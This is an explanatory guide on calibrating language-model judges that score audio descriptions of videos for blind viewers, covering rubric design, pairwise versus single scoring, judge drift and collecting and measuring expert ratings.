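# Calibrated judge models for generated descriptions and how they drift

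## What a judge model does and what can drift

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores text written by another system. Vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, can score descriptions of pictures, film clips and products. The judge reads a description and a rubric, the written instructions that name the qualities to score (its dimensions) and explain each score level. It returns a number, usually with a written reason. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

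A judge model's scores can differ from those that people qualified to judge the descriptions would give, and the size of the difference can change from month to month. Calibrating a judge means bringing its scores into line with expert ratings, which are the scores those qualified people give under the same rubric. Judge drift is a change over time in how well the judge's scores match the standard the experts are meant to apply.

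### What goes in and what comes out

*Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 vision-language models as judges of audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind and low-vision viewers what is on screen. Each model received a video and a structured file containing a transcript of the dialogue and the text of every description segment with its start and end times. The prompt contained a rubric with six dimensions: accuracy, prioritisation, consistency, objectivity, timing, and the choice between narrating in a natural pause and stopping the video to narrate. Each model rated every dimension from 1 ("critical issue") to 5 ("just right") and justified each rating. The file did not show whether a person or a model had written the description.

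The best of these models came about as close to the expert panel's ratings as human raters did, but Do and colleagues found the models' reasoning less reliable and less useful than the comments people wrote. Sensible reasoning also doesn't guarantee a sensible score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave machine-learning research proposals to Mistral-Small 3.2, which wrote a critique tailored to each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

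Some judges also receive a reference description, usually one written by a person for the same material. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026), which covers university lectures, gives its judge the on-screen content, the slide text, the nearby speech, a condensed 45-rule accessibility standard and reference descriptions written by AI models. The judge returns six category scores and an overall score.

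Researchers disagree about whether a reference helps. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparison with a single reference penalises valid alternatives, because two good describers will pick different details for the same three-second pause. Its judge therefore rates descriptions directly against the video and its transcript. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) argues for references, because a judge without one may share components, and therefore blind spots, with the model that wrote the description. If both mistake a cello for a double bass, the judge will miss the error. Both objections are sound, and which matters more depends largely on whether a team can afford good human references for its own material.

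A judge doesn't have to do all the scoring, because some of it is arithmetic. To measure timing, Venugopalan and colleagues turned each description into synthetic speech, placed it on the video's timeline and calculated how many seconds it overlapped with people talking. They did use a judge to match each description to a visual event, which determined how early or late the description came.

### Why long descriptions need a judge

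Older automatic metrics compare a generated text with a reference by counting what they share. CIDEr counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. SPICE breaks both texts into objects, attributes and relations and compares the lists. Researchers designed these metrics for short captions, where the usual error was naming the wrong object. Ananthram and colleagues argue that current models seldom make that mistake and instead attach correct details to the wrong things.

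The invented sentences "The woman in red hands the man a letter" and "The man in red hands the woman a letter" contain exactly the same words, and six of the eight two-word sequences in one also occur in the other. A word-overlap metric gives the second a high score against the first, though a blind viewer who heard the second would believe that the wrong person was in red and that the letter was going the wrong way.

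Ananthram and colleagues show the same failure on a painting of three figures, in which the man on the right pours water. One description got this right, but six established metrics, including CIDEr and SPICE, preferred another that had the central figure pouring. SPICE extracts relations, but according to the paper it ignores which object they belong to. For video, overlap metrics also don't measure whether a description chose the details that matter and whether it came at the right moment, as Do and colleagues point out.

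*AD4EDU* compares a judge model with a metric based on shared character sequences. Psychias and Gao built 250 pairs of lecture descriptions in which one version broke a single category of rule and the other complied. The metric picked the compliant version in about 61% of the pairs it could decide. The judge gave the two versions different overall scores in 72% of pairs, and it scored the compliant version higher in 88% of those. *AD4EDU* calls such figures an upper bound, since the planted defects follow the rubric's own categories and real descriptions fail in messier ways.

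People can catch all of these errors, but it takes time. The art history students who assessed descriptions for Ananthram and colleagues took five minutes on average for an overall comparison and 18 minutes to mark individual mistakes and omissions.

### Scoring one text and comparing two

In single scoring (also called pointwise scoring), the judge reads one description and gives it a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two descriptions of the same material and picks the better one or calls a tie.

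Pairwise comparison is usually better at telling two systems apart. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split the variation in about 350,000 scores of chatbot answers into parts. One part, V(system), comes from real differences between the systems. Another, V(system × judge), comes from a particular judge's liking for a particular system's style. With a single judge, the reliability of the comparison between systems approaches a ceiling as the number of test questions grows:

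ceiling = V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

The number of questions does not appear in the formula, so adding questions cannot raise the ceiling. For single scoring on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, Anand put the ceiling at 0.798 with current judges, which means the judges' individual preferences vary about a quarter as much as the systems do. For pairwise comparison, the ceiling was 0.986.

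The order in which a judge model sees the answers also introduces error. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Zheng and colleagues had already proposed the usual remedy of running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same text wins twice. When Psychias and Gao did this with a judge model given 16-second video clips of lectures, 79% of nearly 3,000 pairs got the same verdict in both orders and 15% flipped with the order.

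Two other results count against pairwise judging. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested the effect of adding features that a judge likes but that are unrelated to quality. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores, which matters a good deal once a team optimises a generator against its judge. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) found no clear gain from pairwise judging on recorded conversations of 25 minutes or more. The strongest text-only judge separated very good from very bad conversations in 91.0% of cases by direct comparison and in 90.3% by single scores, while two weaker judges picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time.

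Single scoring is useful for a team that tracks quality over months because it measures how good each description is. A pairwise win shows only that the new description is better than the old one, and both may be poor. But Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, which makes single scoring more exposed to drift.

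### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers use "calibrated" for two different properties of a judge. Züfle and colleagues use it for agreement with a human scale. Their judges scored the same conversations on visibly different scales, and one consistently scored too low, so the researchers fitted a linear function for each judge to make the distribution of its scores resemble that of the human scores. A linear function with positive slope doesn't change how a judge ranks the conversations, so it can't correct a bad ranking.

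Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, use "calibrated" in a different sense, meaning that the probability a judge states matches how often it is right. If a judge gives each answer in a group a 0.8 chance of being correct, about 80% of them should be correct. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models for this property and found that they tend to state more confidence than their accuracy supports.

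A judge's scores can match expert ratings even if its stated confidence is unreliable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a judge gives the experts' exact score on 60% of descriptions, is never more than a point off, and reports 99% confidence every time. Its scores may be good enough to use, but its confidence figures are worthless. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) treats the two properties as separate goals. From here on, "calibrated" means that a judge's scores match expert ratings.

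### A team and its first cycle

The calculations use an invented team as an example. The team runs a generator, a model that writes spoken descriptions of short videos for blind viewers, and scores the descriptions from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Accuracy is whether the description is true of the video. Coverage is whether it includes what a viewer needs to follow along, clarity is whether a listener can understand it in one hearing, and timing is whether the narration comes close to the action without overlapping the dialogue.

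The team works in cycles. In each cycle, the generator describes 200 new videos and the judge scores every description. Experts then rate 40 randomly chosen descriptions without seeing the judge's scores, and the team compares their ratings with those scores. The judge might be a general model with a careful prompt or a model trained to apply rubrics, such as Prometheus.

One of the 40 clips shows a woman opening an oven full of smoke while a boy waves a towel at the alarm. The generator writes: "A boy opens a smoking oven. A woman waves a towel at the alarm." The judge gives the description 4 for accuracy and explains that the oven, smoke, towel and alarm all appear in the video. The experts give it 2 because it swaps what the two people do. The generator made an error and the judge missed it. The team can change the generator, the judge or both before the next cycle, and each choice affects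 what next month's scores mean.

### Four reasons a score can move

Suppose the average timing score falls between two cycles. The team wants to know whether the generator has become worse, but three other things may also have changed.

The judge may have changed. Many teams use their judge through a provider's interface, and the provider can replace the model without notice. When Zhang and Yang had adjacent versions of the same open models score identical proposals, Qwen 3.6 scored them about a third of a standard deviation more leniently than Qwen 3.5. A score also depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and the code that reads the number out of the judge's reply, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) explain in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. A judge version is therefore one exact combination of model, prompt, rubric, settings and any function that converts raw scores.

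The descriptions can also change while the judge stays the same. When new kinds of video arrive or the generator picks up a new style, the judge may be less accurate on the new descriptions than on the material the team tested it with.

The experts' standard can also change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The paper calls this "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar shifts and asks how much they reflect a real change of standard and how much they are a reaction to the particular outputs being graded. This is hard to determine from the grades alone.

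Researchers disagree about which of these changes to call "judge drift". *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the term for a change in the judge itself, through a silent version update or a new scoring prompt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a fixed judge that loses agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. The definition used here is broader and covers both, since it counts any change in how well scores match the intended expert standard. The distinction still matters in practice because a test that catches a replaced model can miss a fixed judge that is failing on new material.

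The causes are easy to confuse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 80% of the team's videos are cooking clips with long pauses and 20% are vlogs with almost continuous talk. Experts rate the timing of the descriptions 4.2 on average for cooking clips and 3.2 for vlogs. The judge's average is also 4.2 for cooking clips, but it is 3.8 for vlogs, which is 0.6 too high. Over all videos, the experts average 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 4.00, and the judge averages 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 4.12. Each of the four changes below lowers the judge's average to exactly 4.00.

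| What moved | What happened | Judge average | Expert average | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Starting point | 4.12 | 4.00 | +0.12 |
| The judge | A new version scores everything 0.12 lower | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| The descriptions | Vlogs rise from 20% to 50% of videos | 4.00 | 3.70 | +0.30 |
| The experts' standard | Experts become 0.12 stricter; the team rewrites the rubric and the judge follows | 4.00 | 3.88 | +0.12 |
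| The generator | Timing on cooking clips worsens by 0.15 | 4.00 | 3.88 | +0.12 |

The four cases look identical on a dashboard that shows only the judge's average. New expert ratings distinguish some of them, but not always in a useful way. The replaced judge appears perfect only because it is 0.12 too harsh on cooking clips and 0.48 too generous on vlogs, which cancel out in the average. When vlogs take over half the stream, viewers get worse timing on average even though the generator does as well as before on each kind of video, and the judge's average shows less than half of that drop.

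The last two rows agree in every column, although the narration has become worse in only one of the two cases. The team can tell them apart only by having its experts rescore old descriptions and checking whether the scores have changed. It can check whether the judge has changed by having the current version rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of descriptions with frozen expert ratings.

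## Writing the rubric for descriptions

The experts and the judge in the team's cycle work from the same rubric, so a gap in its wording affects both. If it doesn't specify whether a wrong towel colour matters, two experts who watched the clip equally carefully can score the same description differently, and the judge has no single standard to match. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) treats the rubric as a source of uncertainty separate from statistical error and the judge model, and notes that even a one-word criterion such as "harmless" can be split into narrower ones.

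To write a rubric, a team can list what listeners need from a description, group those needs into dimensions that raters can score separately, and define each score level by evidence a rater can point to. The team can then add borderline examples between score levels and test the draft on real output from the generator. After this test, the team usually has to revise the earlier steps.

### From listeners' needs to dimensions

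Do and colleagues began with a professional standard, the Description Key of the Described and Captioned Media Program. They then consulted a professional describer, a blind scientist, an assistive-technology specialist and a blind quality-control specialist who checks commercial audio description. The quality-control specialist kept finding accurate descriptions that listeners couldn't use, because the narration covered essential dialogue, music drowned out the narration or the video paused awkwardly. The researchers therefore added two delivery dimensions to the four content dimensions they took from the Key.

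| Dimension | What the rater checks |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The description identifies people, places and actions correctly |
| Prioritised | It gives the details a listener needs and leaves out the rest |
| Consistent | It keeps the same names, tone and style throughout |
| Equal | It reports what is visible, without bias or needless interpretation |
| Description method | It stops the video only when the natural pauses are too short |
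| Timing and placement | It comes close to the action and doesn't cover dialogue or important sounds |

The Key also requires descriptions to avoid offensive content. Do and colleagues left this requirement out of the scoring because a description either meets it or doesn't. They suggest using it as a filter before scoring.

Two dimensions are separable if a single error lowers the score on only one of them, and the published wording doesn't always ensure this. Under "Accurate", raters judge whether the descriptions were "factually correct and easy to understand", so a true but clumsy description can lose a point for accuracy. One rater gave the description of a pickling video 4 for accuracy and complained that it never mentioned a canning funnel and didn't describe the brine, but omissions belong under "Prioritised".

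Some dimensions also conflict. "Prioritised" favours the inference "a boy in a soccer uniform" over "a boy in a red jersey and tall socks", while "Equal" penalises interpretation. One rater marked down the phrase "looks extremely shocked" in a description of a clip from the film *Elf*, but another could defend it as the quickest way to convey what matters in the shot. A definition alone won't settle such cases, so the rubric needs an example of acceptable interpretation and one of unacceptable interpretation.

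Ananthram and colleagues told their annotators to correct each mistake mentally before looking for omissions, so that a mistake wouldn't also count as an omission. A description that calls a woman a man contains a mistake, but it hasn't left her out. Without this rule, "a man" would lose marks twice and the vaguer "a person" only once, which would favour generic descriptions. The invented team follows the same rule, scoring accuracy only on what a description states and coverage only on what it leaves out.

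### Four rubrics in use

The framework by Do and colleagues is the closest of the four to the team's task. It applies to complete videos of up to five minutes, where a describer can lose track of which eagle is which, and it scores delivery as well as content. Its general scale defines each level by the effect on the listener. A 4 means errors were barely noticeable, and a 2 means following the video took full attention.

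The framework's weakness is vague wording. Many levels depend on words such as "some", "noticeable" and "frequent", without examples to show how much each means. Under "Equal", level 3 describes interpretive language "evident enough to affect neutrality", while level 2 describes "some subjective or unnecessary commentary", which sounds milder. "Equal" was also the content dimension that least clearly separated reliable from unreliable raters, although the wording may not be the reason.

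Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026), in *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, used a rubric to score descriptions of figures in research papers on human-computer interaction. Twelve staff members from university disability offices wrote the descriptions, some alone and some with ChatGPT. The rubric has eight criteria, each worth 0 to 4 points: the type of figure, its overall message, key elements such as axes and labels, trends, distinctive features, clarity, detail, and relevance to the surrounding text. Two researchers applied it to 72 descriptions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for descriptions that staff wrote alone and 0.87 for those written with ChatGPT.

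This rubric is good at finding gaps, but most of its criteria reward a description for mentioning something, whether or not what it says is true. One figure shows three classroom layouts, with yellow dots for electronic beacons. Both descriptions that the paper uses to illustrate the rubric put a beacon at or near the centre of every group in the right-hand layout. In a later study, subject experts rated accuracy separately, and one objected to this detail because some beacons were at the far end and some groups had more than one.

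Ananthram and colleagues' PoSh metric uses a new rubric for every image. Software turns a human reference description and the generated description into two scene graphs, which are lists of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A language model then rates how clearly each item in one graph appears in the other description, from 1 (absent) to 5 (explicit and unambiguous). The average over the reference's items measures omissions, and the average over the generated description's items measures mistakes.

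The smoking-oven clip shows what this catches. Suppose the reference reads "A woman opens a smoking oven. A boy waves a towel at the alarm." In simplified form, it contains nine items:

- five objects: woman, oven, boy, towel, alarm
- one attribute: the oven is smoking
- three relations: the woman opens the oven, the boy waves the towel, the towel moves towards the alarm

The generator swapped the woman and the boy, so its description contains seven of the nine items. If those seven score 5 and the other two score 1, the average is (7 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 9 = 4.1. PoSh identifies which relations are wrong, but the average stays high because every item has the same weight. Ananthram and colleagues chose equal weights to show that the metric works without tuning, and note that users could add their own. The swap also lowers the mistakes average, so PoSh counts one error twice, which the human annotators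 were told to avoid.

The PoSh paper tests its metric on DOCENT, a dataset built for the purpose from 1,750 artworks with expert-written descriptions from the US National Gallery of Art. Four models described 100 of the works. Art history students then marked individual errors in 300 of these descriptions and compared 600 pairs. They agreed only moderately on the comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.51 for mistakes and 0.41 for omissions. PoSh did best on omissions, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the students' judgments. GPT-5, given the image and the reference and asked directly for a score, reached 0.48. On mistakes GPT-5 did better, at 0.60 against PoSh's 0.52. PoSh can also penalise a true detail that the reference leaves out.

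Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, replace graded scores with true-or-false checks written for each image. Three models write and revise a detailed caption, the researchers discard the image unless all three agree on the result, and people verify what remains. One of the three models, Gemini-3-Pro, then turns the caption into checks. "Must-Right" checks cover essential facts, while "Easy-Wrong" checks come from errors that real models made on the same image. The benchmark has 10,718 checks for 1,038 images, an average of about four Must-Right and six Easy-Wrong checks per image. The score is:

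score = G × (Easy-Wrong checks passed / all Easy-Wrong checks)

G is 1 if the description passes every Must-Right check and 0 if it fails any. For the oven clip, "the woman opens the oven" would be a Must-Right check. The swapped description fails it and scores 0, however many details it gets right.

The gate prevents correct details from hiding a serious error, but it gives the same zero to a description with one such error and to one that is wrong throughout. It also becomes stricter as the list grows. A model that passes each check 90% of the time, independently, passes a list of four only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Wei and colleagues found that models pass most single checks but far less often pass the whole Must-Right set, which they call the "reliability gap". Part of that gap arises simply because the chances of passing each check multiply. Discarding images on which the models disagreed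 probably removed some of the hardest ones.

Neither PoSh nor PerceptionRubrics measures timing, since both deal with still images. The captions behind PerceptionRubrics average 770 words, while an audio describer may have three seconds. A spoken description must leave out most of what is visible, so a team that borrows this method should write checks only for what the listener needs.

### A five-level rubric for accuracy

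In the full oven clip, a woman in a red apron opens an oven full of smoke, and a boy waves a blue towel at the alarm. The team writes the following instructions for accuracy.

*Is every statement in the description true of the video? Score only what the description states. Omissions belong under coverage, and awkward wording belongs under clarity. A major error changes who is present, who does what or what happens. A minor error is any other false detail. Count a statement as false if nothing in the video supports it.*

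| Score | Evidence | Example near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No false statements | "A woman opens an oven." The missing smoke lowers coverage, not accuracy. |
| 4 | One minor error and no major error | "A boy waves a green towel." The towel is blue. |
| 3 | Two or more minor errors and no major error | "Her son waves a green towel." Nothing shows that he is her son, and this counts as minor. |
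| 2 | At least one major error, but the main event is right | "A woman opens a smoking oven. A man waves a towel at the alarm." |
| 1 | The main event is wrong or never happened | "A woman takes a cake from the oven. A boy waves goodbye." |

The team tries it on two descriptions:

- "A woman in a white apron opens a smoking oven. A boy waves a green towel at the alarm."
- "A boy opens a smoking oven. A woman waves a towel at the alarm."

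The description with the white apron scores 3. Both colours are wrong, but a listener would still know who did what. The description with the boy at the oven scores 2. It also has just two wrong words, but they reverse the people's roles, which is a major error. It doesn't score 1 because it gets the kitchen emergency right.

The swapped description no longer earns the 4 the judge gave it earlier, because the new wording requires more than the right objects. The team also asks the judge to quote each false statement and give its time in the video before scoring. Do and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence after asking their models only for a justification. One of them, Phi-4, wrote that the descriptions had "noticeable errors" but named none, so nobody could check its reasoning.

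Counting errors works for short clips but becomes unfair as descriptions get longer. A 20-word description with two wrong colours would score 3, and so would a 400-word description with two wrong colours. For longer videos, the team should apply the rubric to each scene separately.

### Levels or checks, fixed or written for each clip

A five-level scale shows how serious a problem is, which helps a team track gradual improvement. It is useful only if raters can tell neighbouring levels apart. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate answers to patients' medical questions on a five-point scale, then merged it into three points for analysis. They found that distinctions such as the one between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation but nothing of value. If a team's experts often disagree about whether a description's accuracy deserves a 3 or a 4, the team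 should consider merging those levels.

Pass/fail checks are easier to verify, and a failed check shows what to fix, but they don't make different judges equally strict. When Wei and colleagues ran the same checks with two judge models, GPT-OSS-120B gave scores about 6% lower than GPT-5.5, although both ranked the three tested models in the same order.

The team's accuracy rubric combines the two approaches. It has five levels, but a description with a major error can score no higher than 2, however many details are correct. The team reports accuracy separately because averaging its four dimensions would hide a low accuracy score. For example, a description with 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would average 4.25.

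A fixed rubric uses the same questions for every clip, so it suits month-to-month comparisons. It is weak at catching omissions, because the rater has to notice them without help. Checks written for a particular clip name the missing fact, but at ten checks per clip, someone would have to write 2,000 checks for 200 new videos in every cycle. Writing only a few per clip is a poor way to save money, since Wei and colleagues found that scores varied more when they used a smaller share of their checks. A model could write them all, but the checks would then contain that model's misreadings of the video.

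The sensible compromise for this team is to use a fixed rubric for all 200 videos and to write checks by hand for a small collection that the team keeps using, such as the anchor set. The team then has to write those checks only once.

### One dimension per call or all at once

The team can send the judge all four dimensions in one request or make a separate request for each. A single request is cheaper because 200 descriptions need 200 calls instead of 800. But a judge may apply a rule differently when the request includes other rules.

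Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested this on chatbot replies in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, found a violation when it checked the reply against only the rule against giving regulated advice. When it checked the same reply against 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, it found no violations, even of that rule.

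Liao and colleagues call this multi-rule inconsistency. The judges were almost always more lenient when a rule was part of a larger set, and for every model tested, inconsistency increased with the size of the set. Clearer rules and further training of the judge reliably helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not.

Inconsistency doesn't show which verdict is correct, since a judge given only one rule might find violations too readily. In the melatonin case, however, the stricter verdict is plainly the better reading. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B, the main judge in PerceptionRubrics, assessed a reply that told a "buzzed" user to take over from a drunker driver. Its reasoning when given all 57 rules was that the reply encouraged safe behaviour.

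The effect on the team's judge may be much smaller, because Liao and colleagues studied yes-or-no verdicts on chatbot replies, while the team scores video descriptions on four graded dimensions. But a few dimensions can still involve many rules. Psychias and Gao's lecture-description judge receives a 45-rule accessibility standard, close to 57. People also struggle with long lists. Raters in Do and colleagues' study, including those with relevant expertise, found it a burden to score six dimensions at once.

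To measure the effect on its own material, the team can have the judge score the 40 descriptions that its experts rated in the first cycle, once with all the dimensions in a single request and once with a separate request for each. It can then compare each set of scores with the experts' ratings. If the single-request scores are higher and further from the experts' ratings, the 600 extra calls are worth paying for. The team should then keep the format it chooses, since adding a fifth dimension to the same request later could make the judge more lenient on the other four.

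### How much detail helps

Longer instructions don't always produce better scores. Ananthram and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5 as ordinary judges on DOCENT, with simple prompts of a few lines for scoring mistakes, omissions and overall quality from 0 to 5. They also tried a prompt with a detailed scoring rubric for each of the three, but it did worse. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the difference could be small.

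In the clinical study by Bologna and colleagues, six physicians assessed 300 answers, written by doctors or by language models, for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. Rating by sentence raised their agreement on correctness from a kappa of 0.74 to about 0.9, but lowered their agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can judge whether a sentence is correct on its own, but its relevance often depends on the whole answer.

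As a judge, GPT-4o did not consistently benefit from the sentence-level instructions. On a three-point scale, its agreement with the physicians rose for correctness and risks but fell for relevance. When the researchers reduced the sentence ratings to a yes-or-no verdict on each answer, agreement fell on all three dimensions.

Despite these results, PoSh works well with a very detailed rubric, a scene graph. It uses Qwen3-14B to answer its questions and reaches a rank correlation of 0.60 with the students' overall preferences on DOCENT. The larger Qwen3-32B reached only 0.29 when asked directly for scores with the same kind of reference. PoSh probably does better because it asks many small questions, each about one concrete fact, and averages the answers in code. A judge given a long prompt still has to find the errors, weigh them and choose a number in one step.

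For the team, this favours short level definitions, with most of the detail in examples of cases that people dispute. Real outputs are the best place to find these cases. Two team members independently score 20 descriptions from the generator, including some obviously weak ones, and discuss every case where their scores differ. The rubric needs an example if they disagreed about how to score an error, such as whether "her son" is major or minor, but not if one of them simply missed an error, such as the wrong towel colour.

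The team then has the judge score a second batch with and without the new example, and keeps the example only if it moves the judge's scores closer to those of the team's most qualified raters. Shankar and colleagues observed that people change their criteria while they grade, so the first draft of the rubric will almost certainly need such changes. The team should make them before it collects the expert ratings for calibration, because later edits to the rubric can shift the judge's scores even when the descriptions stay the same.

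## Collecting the expert ratings

The judge is calibrated to match the experts' ratings, so its scores depend on which experts are chosen. Rating descriptions for blind viewers takes two kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. A sighted expert can check whether a description is true of the video, and a blind viewer can tell whether it lets them follow the video without seeing it.

### Who should rate what

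Both kinds of expert helped write MTG-AD, the dataset that Venugopalan and colleagues built from 433 YouTube videos. Professionals worked in pairs. A sighted writer drafted the narration and fitted it into the pauses, and then a blind partner listened to the finished track and checked that it made sense by ear.

Eight sighted raters scored 42 described videos on 11 dimensions, including accuracy, coverage and timing. Seven blind or low-vision people each heard four videos with two narrations, one by professionals and one by Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. They preferred the professional narration in 15 of the 28 comparisons and rated it significantly higher for accuracy.

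Those accuracy ratings need care because, as Venugopalan and colleagues point out, listeners who can't see the screen judge accuracy by whether the narration is plausible and consistent. "A boy opens a smoking oven" is plausible, so a blind viewer would have no reason to mark it down, even though the woman opened the oven.

"Blind and low-vision" also covers people with very different amounts of sight. Of the 40 such raters in *VideoA11y* (2025), which compares human and AI descriptions of short videos, only six were completely blind. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) recruited 16 people for *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, and 15 of them were totally blind, nearly blind or able to perceive only light. A team should record how much each rater can see, because a rater with some sight may be able to check part of a description.

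Sighted raters and blind or low-vision raters can also want different things from a description. Kreiss and colleagues had both groups rate the same 68 image descriptions. The two groups' ratings correlated on every question, but the blind and low-vision raters tended to score longer descriptions higher, while the sighted raters' scores showed no link with length.

Psychias and Gao found a similar preference for length when four blind or low-vision raters compared 400 pairs of lecture descriptions. The judge's length scores, based on professional guidance, agreed with the raters' choices only 16.5% of the time, because the raters usually preferred the longer version. The raters heard each description on its own, though, so a long one never overlapped with the lecturer's speech. They might have chosen differently in a real lecture.

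Matching professional guidance and matching listeners' preferences are therefore separate goals, and a team has to choose one for each dimension. The invented team asks three sighted professional describers to score accuracy, coverage and timing. Three blind viewers score clarity and mark any moment when they lost track of the video. Those marks can reveal missing information that someone who can see the video wouldn't notice.

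### One professional per language

In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had two professional describers, one for German and one for Italian, each assess 720 film descriptions. A third of the descriptions came from the original professional scripts, a third from a system using GPT-4o and a third from one using smaller Qwen models. The describers watched the clips, marked errors with a set of 24 tags and gave each description one to five stars.

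The professional scripts averaged 4.1 stars in German and 3.3 in Italian. GPT-4o's descriptions averaged 2.4 in German and 2.0 in Italian, and Qwen's averaged 2.0 and 1.8. In Italian, the describer found 0.4 errors per description in the professional scripts, 2.6 in GPT-4o's and 3.5 in Qwen's.

Collecting tags and stars together shows which errors matter most to an expert. In German, descriptions with a wrong action scored 1.73 stars lower on average, while those that left out on-screen text scored 0.57 lower. In Italian, descriptions that confused who did what to whom, the error in the oven clip, scored 1.23 stars lower. Bad descriptions often contained several errors, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one error. They still support the team's decision to treat swapped roles as a major error.

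The study also shows the limits of relying on one rater. The Italian describer never gave five stars, even to professional work. Nobody else rated the same descriptions, so Rios and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gap between the languages came from a stricter rater rather than the scripts.

Each describer rated some descriptions twice, which provided a measure of their consistency. Cohen's kappa between the first and second star ratings was 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. The German describer was much less consistent in applying the "contextual gap" tag, which marks a confusing jump from the previous description. Its kappa was only 0.04, barely above chance, although the tag occurred just 16 times.

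The describer gave one star to 32 samples from a German film's professional script because they were translations of foreign dialogue, not descriptions. The describer explained this in writing, so Rios and colleagues excluded the samples. Without that explanation, the researchers could have mistaken them for very bad descriptions. The published average of 4.1 still seems to include these samples, since the paper's star counts give 4.5 without them.

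### Running the rating sessions

Experts shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote a description. Do and colleagues labelled the three versions for each video A, B and C and reassigned the letters for every video, so a rater who suspected that a machine wrote "A" couldn't apply that suspicion to the next video. They also had the same synthetic voice read every version, because a human recording would have revealed its source.

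The order of the descriptions needs shuffling too. Do and colleagues gave each expert a different random order of videos and varied the order of versions within each video. Otherwise the same descriptions would always come last, when raters are tired. Order matters even more when a rater hears two narrations of one video, because they already know what happens by the second.

Seeing the picture also makes gaps in the narration harder for a rater to notice, because the picture fills them in. Hoppe (2021), in *Evaluation of Automated Image Descriptions for Visually Impaired Students*, had raters assess descriptions of charts and other images first without the image and then with it. The team's describers can adapt this method by listening once with the screen off and writing down what they think is happening, then watching the video and giving their scores.

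Several experts should rate the same descriptions, so that the team can tell a strict rater from a bad description. Training and a detailed rubric don't remove the need for this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of raters scored chatbot answers in Korean from 1 to 5 after a 30-minute training session. They gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time.

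The number of raters needed can be high. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines ratings of toxic text and of chatbot safety. When the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across many items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data and, in one comparison, from 40 to 100 on the safety data. Few teams could hire even 20 professional describers. A team with three should be cautious about interpreting small differences between average ratings.

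Each expert should also give reasons for their scores. Do and colleagues made comments optional to save time, so many ratings had none. The invented team requires a reason for every score below 5, including the words at fault and the time in the video. It also offers a "cannot judge" option, since a forced score for a clip that won't play properly is worse than no score.

Finally, the team stores every individual rating with the rater's identity, the date and the rubric version. It can then calculate a consensus at any time without losing the individual ratings, which can't be recovered from the consensus alone.

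### Measuring agreement

The same measures can compare two experts or compare a judge with an expert. Exact agreement is the share of descriptions that both raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because nearly every description passes.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

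Suppose two describers each pass or fail 100 descriptions. They both pass 70, both fail 12 and disagree on the other 18, each passing 9 that the other fails.

- Observed agreement is (70 + 12) / 100 = 0.82.
- Each describer passes 79 descriptions and fails 21. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 0.79² + 0.21² = 0.668 of them.
- Kappa is (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.46.

The describers achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. If they had agreed on 41 passes and 41 fails, with the same 18 splits, exact agreement would still be 0.82, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.64.

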